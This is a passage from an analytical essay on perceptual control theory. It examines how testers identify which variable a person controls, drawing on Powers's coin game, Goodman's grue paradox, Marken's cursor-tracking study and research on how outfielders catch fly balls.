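Here V_obs is the variance that the variable actually shows, and V_exp is the variance it would have if nobody were controlling it. A score near 1 suggests control and a score near 0 suggests none. MindReadings warns that perimeter can score quite highly while the participant is controlling area. The next table gives the scores for a perfect controller when the three heights occur equally often, with V_exp calculated as if the width had stayed at 4:

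| Heights used | What the subject controls | S for area | S for perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | Area | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Perimeter | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | Area | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | Perimeter | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A tester who tried only area and got a score of 0.92 might well stop there and wrongly conclude that area was the controlled variable. Marken advises testers to keep looking for the definition with the highest score. He also found perimeter particularly difficult to control. Poor control lowers the scores and makes the variables harder to tell apart.

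A tester cannot distinguish control of area from control of the logarithm of area, whatever heights the tester uses. Keeping the logarithm at ln 16 keeps the area at 16, so the right width o at height d is 16/d in both cases. Since ln(d × o) = ln d + ln o, one subject might multiply the height by the width while another adds their logarithms, and both would choose the same widths.

Two places on the same contour line on a map have the same height, whether the map is in metres or feet. Similarly, an input function that computes area puts 2 by 8, 4 by 4 and 8 by 2 rectangles on one contour. The tester can discover the contour from the subject's behaviour, but not the number that the subject's nervous system attaches to it.

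A subject with a single reference value reveals only the contour of the input function at that value. Suppose someone's input function follows area for rectangles with areas up to 20 and gradually changes to perimeter for larger ones. A tester would never discover this as long as the subject kept the area close to 16, but might discover it by giving the subject a larger circle to match.

In *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, Cipresso (2026) proposes a general way to score a set of disturbances. For each pair of rival models, the tester finds the disturbance in the set that makes their predictions differ most. The set's score is the smallest of these differences. If area and perimeter are the only rivals, heights between 3.9 and 4.1 score barely above zero, and heights between 2 and 6 score much higher. Adding the logarithm of area as a third rival reduces the score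 to zero for every set of heights, because its predictions never differ from those for area, so the tester has to treat the two as one model.

For Cipresso, a model can also be said to match a person only over a stated range of disturbances, measurements and times. By that standard, a tester who has used heights between 3 and 5 has found a controlled variable for those heights, and can't assume it will be the same at a height of 20.

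### Controlling several variables at once

Subjects often have more than one goal, which makes their input functions harder to identify. Powers (2003), in *PCT and Engineering Control Theory*, describes a simulation with many control systems acting on the same environmental variables. Each system senses its own randomly weighted sum of those variables and can keep that sum near its own reference value. Powers calls this a worst case because an observer who saw only the environmental variables could not tell what any of the systems was controlling.

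Suppose the subject can now adjust both the width w and the height h of the rectangle, and the tester can disturb both. One person might separately want w to be 6 and h to be 4. Another might want w + h to be 10 and w − h to be 2. A 6-by-4 rectangle would satisfy both people.

In Powers's simulation, each system acts on the variables with the same weights that it uses to sense them. For the person controlling the sum and the difference, with a gain of G in each system, the effects on the width and height are

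effect on w = G[(10 − w − h) + (2 − w + h)] = 2G(6 − w)

effect on h = G[(10 − w − h) − (2 − w + h)] = 2G(4 − h)

The other person would produce exactly these effects with a gain of 2G. No disturbance to the width or the height can therefore distinguish the two people, even though neither the sum signal nor the difference signal is a rescaled width or height.

The tester might be able to tell the two people apart when one of them changes a goal. If the person controlling the sum raises its reference value from 10 to 12, the width and height both increase by about 1 when the gain is high. If the other person changes one goal, only the width or only the height changes. The tester would have to wait for such a change, and the result would not be conclusive, because someone with separate goals could change both at once.

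### Levels and categories

Perceptual control theory also holds that people build complex perceptions out of simpler ones. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, asked sixteen students to control one of three aspects of an animated display: a shape, a motion or a sequence. Someone who could perceive the shapes but not their order might keep a shape correct for as long as the experimenter asked, but would do nothing if a disturbance put the shapes in the wrong order.

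Differences in categories can show up in a similar way. Suppose a householder perceives a room only as cold, comfortable or hot, and "comfortable" covers everything from 18°C to 22°C. When the temperature drifts from 19°C to 21°C, this person leaves the heating alone, whereas someone who notices every half degree turns it down. The rescaling argument does not cover this case, because categorizing gives different temperatures the same signal, and no output function can recover the lost difference. But the tester won't find out where a category boundary is unless a disturbance takes the room across it.

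Some differences in organisation leave no trace. Suppose that a subject has two control systems, one above the other, and that both sense the same variable q. The upper system has a reference value of 11, multiplies its error by 10, and sends the result to the lower system as a reference value. The lower system multiplies its own error by 9. The subject's output is then

o = 9[10(11 − q) − q] = 9(110 − 11q) = 99(10 − q)

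A single system with a gain of 99 and a reference value of 10 would produce the same output. In real organisms, the levels would probably sense different things and work at different speeds, which would give a tester more evidence. Even so, a three-level model that Powers tried in the harsher version of his tracking task behaved just like a real subject, except on the first move.

### Conscious experience

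In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another, and the other way round. Both men would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both could sort the flowers correctly. Locke thought nobody could discover the difference. Philosophers call this case the *inverted spectrum*.

Human colour vision may be too asymmetrical for one person's colour experiences to be inverted relative to another's without any detectable difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, and people can distinguish more steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. If someone's colour experiences were simply rotated, that person would judge the most vivid "blue" things to be lighter than the most vivid "yellow" ones, and would be unable to tell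 apart some bluish reds that other people can distinguish. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* points out that such differences, for example in how people sort coloured chips, might be detectable in principle but extremely subtle.

Some philosophers avoid this problem by imagining creatures whose range of colours is perfectly symmetrical, or who see only black, white and grey. Others argue that no range of colours could be symmetrical. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, deny that two people whose states have all the same causes and effects could have different experiences.

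The test for the controlled variable doesn't depend on who is right. If a rotation of someone's colours made some reds indistinguishable, the input function would be different, and a tester with coloured lights might be able to detect that. If the experiences changed while every signal, reference value and output stayed the same, the equations of the loop wouldn't change, because they contain no term for what a signal feels like, and the subject would respond to every disturbance as before.

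## The argument that the test assumes shared perception

The tester can choose a candidate variable only in her own terms. This gives rise to an argument that a passed test takes for granted the match between tester and subject that it seems to reveal:

1. The tester can test only variables that she can define.
2. A passed test shows that something protected the candidate variable from the disturbances she applied.
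3. Other variables, which other input functions would define, would have come through those disturbances equally well.
4. No finite set of disturbances excludes all of these rivals.
5. To choose one of the survivors, she has to assume that the subject divides up the world as she does.
6. The results cannot verify her assumption, because they fit every surviving candidate.

If all six premises are true, the tester learns only what the subject would control if he perceived the world as the tester does. The fifth premise is the weakest. Powers and other control theorists debated parts of this argument, but they did not formulate the six-step version.

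### The coin game

Powers devised a game in which one person tries to discover a pattern that another is controlling. BluWiki's *Perceptual control theory/Demonstrations* traces it to his 1973 book, and *Do it yourself* (Runkel, 2003) gives the rules. The subject arranges four coins on a table and writes down a description of the pattern he has in mind. The tester has to identify the pattern without discussing it. She moves one or more coins. If that spoils the pattern, the subject must correct it by returning the coin or moving it somewhere else that restores the pattern. If it doesn't, he waits or says "No error." The tester continues until she is certain she can make three moves that he will correct and three that he won't. If he confirms this, they compare descriptions.

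A tester can easily misidentify what the subject is controlling. Runkel warns that the tester may settle on a geometric pattern when the subject was keeping the coins in order by date or alphabetically by name (dime, nickel, penny, quarter). Even after six correct predictions, the tester and the subject may describe the pattern differently. In his example, the tester says that the subject was making a Z, the subject says it was an N, and an onlooker had thought it was a zigzag.

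BluWiki lists "different verbal descriptions for same perception" as one thing the game demonstrates. Sometimes the difference is only verbal, but six correct predictions don't show that. Suppose the coins start at the corners of a square, where the strokes of a Z or an N could end. Let "Z" mean that the top two coins are level with each other, and so are the bottom two. Let "N" mean that the left two coins are vertically aligned, and so are the right two. A rectangle must meet both conditions. The table gives the effect of eight moves, each starting from the square.

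| Move | Z | N | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Top right coin up and to the right | Spoiled | Spoiled | Spoiled |
| 2. Top left coin up and to the left | Spoiled | Spoiled | Spoiled |
| 3. Bottom left coin down and to the left | Spoiled | Spoiled | Spoiled |
| 4. Both right-hand coins the same distance to the right | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| 5. Both top coins the same distance up | Intact | Intact | Intact |
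| 6. All four coins the same distance to the right | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| 7. Top right coin straight to the right | Intact | Spoiled | Spoiled |
| 8. Top right coin straight up | Spoiled | Intact | Spoiled |

A tester thinking of a Z can make the first six moves and correctly predict every response of a subject thinking of an N. By the rules of the game, she has found the pattern. Move 7 would prove her wrong, because the subject would correct a move that she expected him to ignore. The N and the rectangle would both remain possible until move 8 eliminated the rectangle.

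### Variables that the tester cannot sense

Premise 1 is true, but it is about the tester's definitions, not her senses. A person can't feel the electric field around a fish, but can define it in volts per metre, measure it with electrodes and disturb it.

Powers compared a photocell with an eye during an email debate among eight control theorists about how anyone can know about the world (Andrews, Cziko and colleagues, 1992, in *Closed Loop*). The photocell produces the angle of a needle and the eye produces nerve impulses, and neither result is in units of light. A reading of 12.5678241 means nothing until someone supplies the units, the range of wavelengths and a theory of what the meter measures. So although an instrument lets the tester define variables beyond her senses, she still relies on her own theories to say what they are.

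The experimenter doesn't have to think of every candidate individually. A computer could try thousands of weighted sums of her measurements, although she would still have to choose what to measure and decide to add the measurements. She also doesn't need a definition before she explores. In the coin game, she can move coins without knowing the pattern and see which moves the subject corrects. She does need a definition to say what the subject is defending, and a word is not enough. "Z" and "N" were as vague as "size" was in the MindReadings demonstration until each had a rule that a move could break.

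Premise 2 needs little defence. Something did protect the candidate variable, even if it was only a spring.

### Which rivals a disturbance can separate

In the late 1950s, Powers and Clark built a machine to trace curves of equal radiation in the beam of a hospital's cobalt-60 treatment unit. A control system moved a tiny probe to keep its radiation reading constant. As Powers recalled in Andrews and colleagues, some of the first curves were strange because the long stem holding the probe was also sensitive to radiation. The machine was controlling the combined effect of radiation on the tip and the stem, while its builders thought it was controlling radiation at the tip alone. If the stem had always stayed outside the beam, the combined effect would have been the same as the effect at the tip, and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

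People can cause the same confusion. In *Just Following Instructions*, a demonstration on Marken's website, the person's task is to control the size of a target disk that appears with other disks. While the other disks stay the same, the person seems to control the target's size. When the other disks vary, the person turns out to be controlling the relationship between the target and those disks.

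These cases support premise 3 only for a limited set of conditions, because the rivals did equally well until a new disturbance separated them. Such rivals are common because people can perceive the same thing in many ways. Powers (1994), in *Objective modeling vs direct experience*, gives the example of a cube, from which a person might derive a rate of spin or a spatial relationship with another object. Two people watching the same cube could be controlling different things about it.

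Some rival hypotheses about the controlled variable do equally well under every disturbance. Suppose one subject wants no three coins to lie on one line, and another wants every three coins to form a triangle. Three coins form a triangle exactly when they don't lie on one line, so both descriptions fit the same arrangements. If both subjects apply their descriptions perfectly, no move will bring a correction from only one of them.

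Now suppose a third subject wants the coins to form a square. If the tester starts with a square and pushes one coin outward along the diagonal, the coins no longer form a square, but no three of them lie on a line. The third subject corrects this and the other two do not. (Pushing the coin inward to the centre of the square would be useless, since all three subjects would correct it.)

The first two subjects' descriptions are equivalent, but the test might still tell the subjects apart if they judged the coins imperfectly. Suppose the first counts three coins as a line if they are within 5° of straight, and the second doesn't count anything under 5 square centimetres as a triangle. The centres of three touching coins, each 2 cm across, form a triangle with 60° angles but an area of only 1.7 square centimetres, so only the second subject objects. If two coins are 40 cm apart and a third is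 halfway between them but half a centimetre off the line, the triangle has an area of 10 square centimetres but the line bends by only about 3°, so only the first subject objects.

The available materials can also hide the difference between two possible controlled variables. With one dime, penny, nickel and quarter, putting the coins in order of diameter also puts them in order of weight, so no rearrangement can show which of the two a subject is controlling. The tester could find out by replacing the quarter with a large, light plastic disk, which belongs at one end of the row by size and at the other by weight. Or she could remove both possibilities from the start. Runkel mentions a teacher, Charles Tucker, who plays the game with identical paper disks or poker chips.

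Premise 4 holds if the subject could be controlling any pattern at all. If the tester records only whether the subject corrects each move, eight moves can give at most 2⁸, or 256, sets of results. There are far more than 256 possible patterns, so some must give the same results. She can learn more from where the subject puts the coins, but a finite number of measurements with limited precision still has a finite number of possible results.

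The premise fails if the experimenter has good reason to limit the possibilities. If the subject has agreed to control one of three cursors, a few disturbances are enough to identify which one. The possibilities can be limited and still infinite in number. Suppose she knows that the subject is keeping ax + by constant, where x and y are quantities she can measure and a and b are fixed numbers she doesn't know. She raises x by 2, and the subject lowers y by 6. If control is nearly perfect, 2a is about equal to 6b, so a is about three times b. One disturbance has excluded all other ratios, to within the accuracy of her measurements. She knew the form of the subject's input function but didn't need to have that function herself.

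### Rivals that wait until after the test

The best-known example of a rival that differs only in untried conditions comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, so if t is still in the future, every one of them is also grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds that nobody examines until after t.

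The coin game has the same problem. A subject who wrote down "an N for the first eight moves, then a rectangle" would respond to all eight moves in the table exactly as someone who wanted an N throughout would. A ninth move could distinguish these two subjects, but it would not distinguish the one who wanted an N throughout from a third who planned to switch after the ninth. Whenever the tester stops, the responses will also fit some goal that changes later.

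She might reply that these rivals are absurd because they change halfway through and an N doesn't. Goodman answered that whether a property seems to change depends on the vocabulary one starts with. An object is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. To someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen", green is the odd property, because a green thing is grue if someone examines it before t and bleen otherwise.

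Goodman therefore justified preferring "green" by its past use rather than its simplicity. He said that people should prefer *entrenched* terms, the ones that they and others have often used in past predictions. A tester's entrenched terms are human ones, so his solution gives premise 5 some support. When she prefers "keeps to the centre line" to "keeps to the centre line until Friday and the verge afterwards", she relies on human habits of description.

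But the difficulty applies to all reasoning from past cases to new ones. Someone who rejected the test because of grue would also have to doubt that a coin dropped tomorrow will fall. And a subject that switched on Friday would need some way to detect that it was Friday, and a tester could look for that mechanism.

### What the tester has to assume

The tester can avoid premise 5 altogether by declining to choose. After the first six moves in the table, she can report that the subject is controlling a Z, an N, a rectangle or something else that fits. If she does choose, she needs an assumption that favours one survivor over the others, but it need not be that the subject perceives as she does. In the example of ax + by, she assumed only that the input function adds two quantities in fixed proportions. She could assume this about an animal whose senses are nothing like hers. (Whether she would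 be right is another matter.)

In a review of Marken's book *Doing Research on Purpose*, the linguist Bruce Nevin (2015) came close to this subject when he wrote that finding a controlled variable "cannot be done without taking the point of view of the subject." He asked what perception a greylag goose is controlling when she rolls an egg. Nevin wants the tester to work out the goose's point of view, whereas the tester in premise 5 attributes her own to the goose. His position is therefore nearly the opposite of premise 5, although the two sound similar. He contrasts the tester with an engineer, who knows in advance which variables a machine is meant to control. The tester's idea of the goose's point of view will still be a human idea, but if it is wrong, the goose may not behave as the tester predicts.

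Powers argued in Andrews and colleagues that people are unlikely all to be organised in the same way, even if they behave in roughly the same way, because human brains differ greatly in anatomy. He had also proposed a set of levels of perception, based largely on his own experience, which raised the question of whether other people had them. Powers (1994), in *Experience, Reality, and HPCT*, treated this as a matter of observation, since every undamaged adult should report the levels if they are universal.

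Reports would help, but Powers himself had given a good reason not to rely on them. If 60 people out of 100 say "no" when asked whether they favour abortion, a pollster counts 60 identical answers, even though some of those people may mean "not even to save the mother's life" and others "not in general". Two people who both report perceiving relationships, or both say they were making an N, could also mean different things by the same words. The subject's written description in the coin game is therefore further evidence of what he perceives, but it doesn't show his perception directly.

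### Refuting a match

Passing the test doesn't prove a match (premise 6), but failing it can count strongly against one. If the tester thinks of a Z and the subject corrects move 7, the tester has good evidence that they were not perceiving the same pattern. A failed test can still miss control that exists. In the coin game, the subject may not have been paying attention, which the tester can check by repeating the move. Runkel's claim is therefore too strong. He says that the test can't prove control infallibly, but can infallibly rule it out when a disturbance has exactly the effect that physics predicts.

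Marken's game with three characters shows how a failure can reveal a gap in the tester's list. The program compares only the three candidates that Marken chose in advance. Suppose the player is instead making the midpoint between characters 1 and 2 follow an intended path. If the path and the three disturbances are independent and equally variable, as before, the position of character 1 will be

C1 = path + (D1 − D2)/2

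If the path and each disturbance have a variance of 1, C1 has a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.5 with D1, so their correlation is 0.5/√1.5, or about 0.41. The next table compares this player with one who controls character 1 perfectly.

| What the player controls | Character 1 | Character 2 | Character 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Midpoint of characters 1 and 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

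(The figures are each character's correlation with its own disturbance.)

A program that always picked the lowest correlation would choose character 1 or character 2 by chance. A tester who looked at the figures would see that none was near zero and infer that the player was not controlling any one character well. She would know that her list was incomplete, though not that the midpoint was the answer.

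A passed test can also be good evidence without being proof, particularly if the tester chose it because rival hypotheses predicted different results. In the *Closed Loop* debate, the psychologist Martin Taylor imagined a deceitful Nature that fools an observer's senses. He said a passive observer would be easy to deceive, but when observers choose what to test and how, "the deceit becomes much harder to sustain." As an example, he said that you perceive a set of touches when someone else touches an object to your hand, but you perceive an object when you handle it yourself. Taylor was discussing how people know the physical world, but his point applies equally well to a tester who chooses her disturbances to find out what a subject is controlling.

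Powers relied on the same kind of evidence. He would fit a model to someone's hand movements as they followed a target moving in a triangular pattern, then use the model with the same settings to predict their movements when the target moved randomly and a second disturbance pushed the cursor. A wrong model might fit the first run by luck but would be less likely to predict the second.

### The dispute about what lies behind perception

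Partway through the debate in Andrews and colleagues, Marken asked Powers and the psychologist Wayne Hershberger to describe in about two sentences what they were debating. He wondered whether Hershberger was arguing that there was no physical environment. A fair answer would be that both men thought people have no access to the world except through experience, but only Powers thought it still made sense to guess what lies behind that experience.

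Powers imagined a "Reality Box" covered in buttons and lights. The buttons stand for a person's actions and the lights for their perceptions. Nobody can open the box, but people can build a model of its contents that predicts which lights each button will affect. The model may be wrong even if all its predictions have been correct. For example, the box may contain a radio transmitter and receiver where the model has a wire.

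But Powers was sure that the box contained something, because its lights sometimes change when nobody is pressing a button, and people often have to press different buttons to produce the same light. So the best evidence for an outside world is that people have to keep cancelling disturbances they did not cause. Nevin added that control is impossible unless the control loop passes through an environment, which he called "boss reality".

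The tester also can't observe the subject's perception directly. She sees his actions and guesses at his input function, but she can observe his environment independently. Powers imagined drawing an organism and its environment side by side on a sheet of paper. The person drawing can see both, while the organism has only its own signals and can't tell whether the object in front of it is solid or a hologram. Similarly, the tester can measure a room's temperature separately from whatever the subject senses. Her measurements depend on her own perception, as Powers insisted, so she can't compare either person's perception with reality itself. She can still find out whether the subject responds to a change that she can measure.

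Richards and von Glasersfeld (1979), in *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality*, drew a more sceptical conclusion from Powers's theory, a position they called *radical constructivism*. They argued that knowledge consists of regularities that an organism constructs in its own experience, not a copy of a world outside. An observer can distinguish a frog from its environment, but the frog cannot, because it has only its signals. The same is true of people when they consider themselves as organisms. Richards and von Glasersfeld criticised Powers for writing that people have no inkling of what they are really doing to the external world "save for physics", because physics too is a product of human brains.

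They came close to premise 5 when they asked why other people seem to live in the same world. They answered that we construct "other people" in our experience by crediting certain objects with goals organised like our own. It is therefore unsurprising that those people act in ways we can understand.

That may explain why a tester expects the subject to be like her, but not why he so often surprises her. When the subject corrects move 7, he does something she had ruled out. Richards and von Glasersfeld could reply that the correction is also part of her experience, and that she simply revises her construction. That is enough for the test, because she has still learned that he was not making a Z.

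Hershberger objected that Powers was treating two questions as one. The first is whether experience corresponds to a reality beyond all experience. Hershberger said that nobody could ever check this, so the claim that it does is empty. The second is whether signals inside a nervous system correspond to things outside it, which he thought neurophysiologists determine all the time. Whether a subject's signal follows the area of a rectangle or its perimeter is a question of the second kind, so a tester can investigate it without first refuting scepticism about the external world.

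He also maintained that a supposed difference is not real if it makes no difference in experience. Someone who sorts coloured chips differently from other people sees colours differently. But if two people would sort *all possible* chips the same way, he thought it meaningless to say that they might see different colours. By the same reasoning, if two subjects would respond identically to every possible disturbance, there would be no difference between them for a tester to miss.

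This would answer premise 6 for the subjects who apply "no three on a line" and "every three form a triangle" perfectly. It doesn't help a tester who has made only the first six moves in the coin game, because an N and a Z differ and she hasn't yet made the move that would show the difference.

Powers's discussion of reverse engineering suggests a further limit. Engineers who want to copy a competitor's computer chip write down what it does, and a separate team designs a new chip from that description alone. The copy works in the same socket, but some of its circuits may be quite different from the original's. Opening the chips could reveal these differences, but testing only their inputs and outputs might never do so.

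## Telling rival variables apart in human tracking and catching

People are the easiest subjects to test, because their eyes are much like the tester's and they will usually do what she asks. Even so, researchers have argued since the 1990s about which variable people control when they run to catch a ball. More than one variable is also plausible in the much simpler task of keeping a cursor level with a moving target.

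### Distance or angle

In a 2014 study, Marken compared two explanations of the simpler task. A target moves up and down a screen at random, and the participant moves a mouse forward and back to keep the cursor level with the target. The participant seems to be controlling the vertical distance between the two, but could instead be controlling the slope of an imaginary line from the cursor to the target, because the cursor is off to one side.

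Let t be the height of the target, c the height of the cursor and s the horizontal separation between them. The two possible perceptual signals are

distance: p = k(t − c)

angle: p = arctan[(t − c)/s]

where k is a constant. (Marken writes the second formula with an arcsine in some places and an arctangent in others. For small angles they are nearly the same.)

When the target moves, both variables change, and bringing the cursor level with the target again corrects both. Marken therefore changed s from trial to trial and compared people's tracking with that of two computer models, one for each variable.

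He had only two participants. One was identified as "RM", his own initials, and the other was Martin Taylor, who had taken part in the *Closed Loop* debate and wrote the tracking program. Each did ten one-minute trials, one with a slow target and one with a fast target at each of five separations from 0 to 980 pixels (20 cm).

Marken scored each trial by comparing the variance of t − c with the variance of t, which is the variance t − c would have had if the participant hadn't moved the mouse. Both participants tracked less accurately as the separation increased. The angle model did too, and the squared correlation (R²) between its scores and the human scores averaged 0.99. The distance model tracked about equally well at every separation, and its R² averaged 0.51.

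R² is a lenient test of both models because it doesn't depend on the level of the scores or the direction of the correlation. The angle model could get an R² of 0.99 while tracking much better than either person at every separation. The distance model fitted to RM's trials did slightly better as the separation increased, while RM did worse, but R² doesn't show this difference because squaring the correlation removes its sign.

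Marken then added random noise equal to 3% of the output range to the angle model's output, which brought its scores down to human levels. For the distance model, he supposed that people stop noticing small differences in height when the target and cursor are far apart. He made the model ignore height differences below a threshold, and fitted four thresholds that were larger for wider separations. The two models now matched the scores about equally well, but the distance model needed four extra numbers to the angle model's one.

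To choose between the models, Marken compared their cursor movements with the participants' moment by moment. The angle model matched more closely at every separation, particularly the wide ones. He reports the difference as statistically significant for both participants (t = 3.37 for Taylor and 2.76 for RM, each with 4 degrees of freedom). Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05, so RM's result is borderline.

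The recordings also suggest why the thresholds failed. A model that ignores small errors lets its cursor stay a constant distance from the target. The people's cursors, like the angle model's, wandered around the target, and they wandered more widely when the separation was wider.

### The same goal with a different gain

Marken concluded that the distance hypothesis "can be rejected". I think the evidence rules out only the two distance models that he tried.

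Both variables are zero in exactly the same state, when the cursor is level with the target. The two models therefore have the same goal and differ only in how strongly they pursue it. In the angle model, a small change in t − c changes the signal by

k_i = s/[s² + (t − c)²]

times as much, which is close to 1/s when the error is small. Doubling the separation therefore roughly halves the loop gain. (Marken describes this decline as exponential, but it is a reciprocal.) If the gain were 80 at a separation of 5 cm, it would be 20 at 20 cm, and a slow 10 cm movement of the target would leave an error of about 0.5 cm instead of 0.1 cm.

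Now imagine a subject who perceives distance but whose output gain falls as s increases. For small errors, the two subjects' outputs are

angle: o = k_o[0 − (t − c)/s]

distance: o = (k_o/s)[0 − (t − c)]

The second subject could match the arctangent exactly by applying it to the error instead of the perception. If both subjects had the same noise, they would then make identical cursor movements on every trial, so Marken's detailed comparison could not tell them apart. As with the internal scale, only the product of the input and output constants can be inferred from the subject's actions.

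Marken adjusted each model's gain to fit the human scores. He must have kept each gain the same across separations, because a distance model with a different gain at each separation could have reproduced the decline.

The angle model still has the advantage of explaining the decline without an extra assumption, whereas the distance model can explain it only if its gain falls. The gain could plausibly fall because people can't look directly at two things 20 cm apart at once, so they may judge the difference in height less precisely and respond to it more cautiously. Their perception of the distance could also become noisier, which would make the cursor wander instead of trailing at a fixed distance. At a separation of zero, however, the angle model's formula turns even the smallest error into an angle of 90°, and Marken doesn't explain how his program dealt with this.

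A better test would give the participant a different goal. The cursor would start 50 pixels below the target, at a horizontal separation of 200 pixels, and the participant would have to preserve that arrangement. The experimenter would then slide the target sideways until the separation was 400 pixels. A participant controlling vertical distance would keep the cursor 50 pixels below the target, while one controlling angle would move it to 100 pixels below. A participant controlling distance would move it to 100 pixels only if their reference value also doubled.

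Marken used simulations because, he said, participants could not compensate for the effect of s on the angle. In this version they could.

### What a fielder might hold constant

A baseball outfielder has to reach the place where the ball will land by the time the ball does. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out how the fielder could do this without knowing where that place is. As McLeod and Dienes explain, his method uses α, the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. For a ball coming straight towards a stationary fielder, the tangent of α rises at a constant rate if and only if the fielder is standing where the ball will land.

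The proof is short if air resistance is negligible. Let the ball travel horizontally at speed u and stay in the air for time T. At time t its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing place is u(T − t). For a fielder standing there,

tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [u(T − t)] = gt/(2u)

This rises steadily with t. The next table gives tan α for a ball with u = 20 metres per second and T = 4 seconds, taking g as 10.

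| Time | Fielder at the landing place | Fielder 8 m too far back | Fielder 8 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2 s | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 3 s | 0.75 | 0.54 | 1.25 |

The fielder who is too far back sees tan α rise more and more slowly, while the one who is too far forward sees it rise faster and faster, and the ball goes over their head. If the fielder who is too far back runs forward at a steady 2 metres per second, they will arrive just in time, and tan α will rise by about 0.23 every second of the run.

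Chapman suggested that fielders run so that tan α changes at a constant rate. Researchers call this strategy *optical acceleration cancellation* because it keeps the acceleration of tan α at zero. It doesn't cover balls hit to one side. For those, McLeod, Reed and Dienes proposed that the fielder also controls how quickly they have to turn to keep looking at the ball.

Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser offered a different explanation in 1995, the *linear optical trajectory*. *Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions* (Wang, McBeath and Sugar, 2014) defines it as running so that the ball's image rises in a straight line across the background. The fielder does this by keeping the sideways and upward speeds of the image in a constant ratio.

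Marken's own candidate is *optical velocity*, the rate at which α itself rises. In his model, the fielder also controls how far the ball appears to one side of straight ahead. The model differs slightly from Chapman's strategy. For the fielder at the landing place in the table, α rises by 14.0° in the first second, 12.5° in the second and 10.3° in the third.

The remaining possibility is that a fielder controls none of these, and instead predicts where the ball will land and runs there.

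### Why the path of the image proves little

*Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* recounts several studies which found that catchers run in a way that keeps optical acceleration close to zero, so that tan α rises steadily. But by Chapman's result, a fielder who knew the landing place and ran there at a steady speed, arriving just in time, would also keep optical acceleration at zero. The steady rise of tan α could therefore be a by-product of successful catching. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, also pointed out that the studies supporting Chapman's strategy had ignored the delay between seeing and moving, and the time a catcher takes to change speed.

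Other researchers studied balls that nobody could catch, and Marken reviewed their dispute in 2005. Shaffer and McBeath had found that the image of an uncatchable ball kept to a nearly straight line for longer than its optical acceleration stayed constant, and took this as evidence for the linear trajectory. McLeod, Reed and Dienes replotted the same paths and found that tan α accelerated, which correctly indicated that the balls would go over the fielder's head. They took this as evidence for optical acceleration.

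Marken ran a computer model of a fielder that controlled optical velocity and the sideways angle instead of either rival variable. When he hit balls over its head, their images followed nearly straight lines, and tan α accelerated when he replotted them. A fielder controlling other variables could therefore have produced both sides' evidence.

He then applied the test to the model, pretending not to know what it controlled. A simulated wind pushed the ball left and right in flight. This disturbance had a correlation of 0.98 with the sideways movement of the image relative to home plate, so the model was not controlling for the straight line. Its correlation with the ball's angle from straight ahead was −0.01, which showed that the model was controlling that angle. The simulated fielder caught the ball with and without the disturbance, so the disturbance was weak enough for it to oppose.

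This exercise shows that the test can work when the right variable is among the candidates, but it doesn't show what real fielders control. Marken also admitted that the simulated wind was unrealistically strong.

Shaffer and other colleagues had tried something similar with dogs in 2004, using Frisbees because they can change direction in the air. When a Frisbee swerved, the researchers could describe the path of its image as two joined straight lines, or three in one case. Marken replied that three straight lines would also fit the path of the ball in his disturbed simulation rather well, although his model was not controlling straightness. Each additional line a researcher allows makes a good fit weaker evidence that the pursuer is controlling straightness.

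### Changing the flight of the ball

Virtual reality gives an experimenter much finer control over the disturbance. *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) compared optical acceleration, the linear trajectory and prediction of the landing place. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), participants wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square while the equipment recorded the positions of their heads and gloves. Some balls followed physically impossible paths.

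The critical disturbance was a change in the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Suppose the ball is off to the fielder's right and its image suddenly starts to climb more slowly. A fielder who keeps the image on a straight line must also slow its sideways movement by changing how they run to the side. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration and uses a separate rule for sideways movement only has to change how fast they run forward or back. Fink and colleagues found that the results matched optical acceleration cancellation and conflicted with both rivals. Warren told Brown University (2010) that this went against popular theories in which people have a model of physical laws in their heads.

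Advocates of the linear trajectory were not persuaded. Wang and colleagues argued that virtual reality is not realistic enough for precise, rapid actions such as catching, partly because the displays are coarse and slow to react. They also cited evidence for the linear trajectory from people catching real footballs.

In *Chasin' choppers* (Shaffer, Marken and colleagues, 2013), participants chased real toy helicopters that flew unpredictable paths, while the researchers continuously tracked both pursuer and helicopter. A model that controlled optical velocity best matched the pursuers' movements over the ground, but a series of straight optical trajectories best matched the path of the helicopter's image. This time, controlling optical acceleration did not give the best match on either measure.

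The choice between these two models depends on which measurement matters more. I would give more weight to the movements over the ground, because they are what the subject does, and because the straight-line model can start a new line whenever the helicopter swerves. But the pursuer's position helps determine where the image appears, so a correct model should match both measurements. Shaffer and colleagues called for further research to distinguish the two models.

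It is hard to say why optical acceleration did best in one study and worst in the other. People may pursue helicopters differently from balls. Chapman's proof also assumes a ball that follows a parabola, so someone chasing a hovering helicopter would have less reason to use his strategy.

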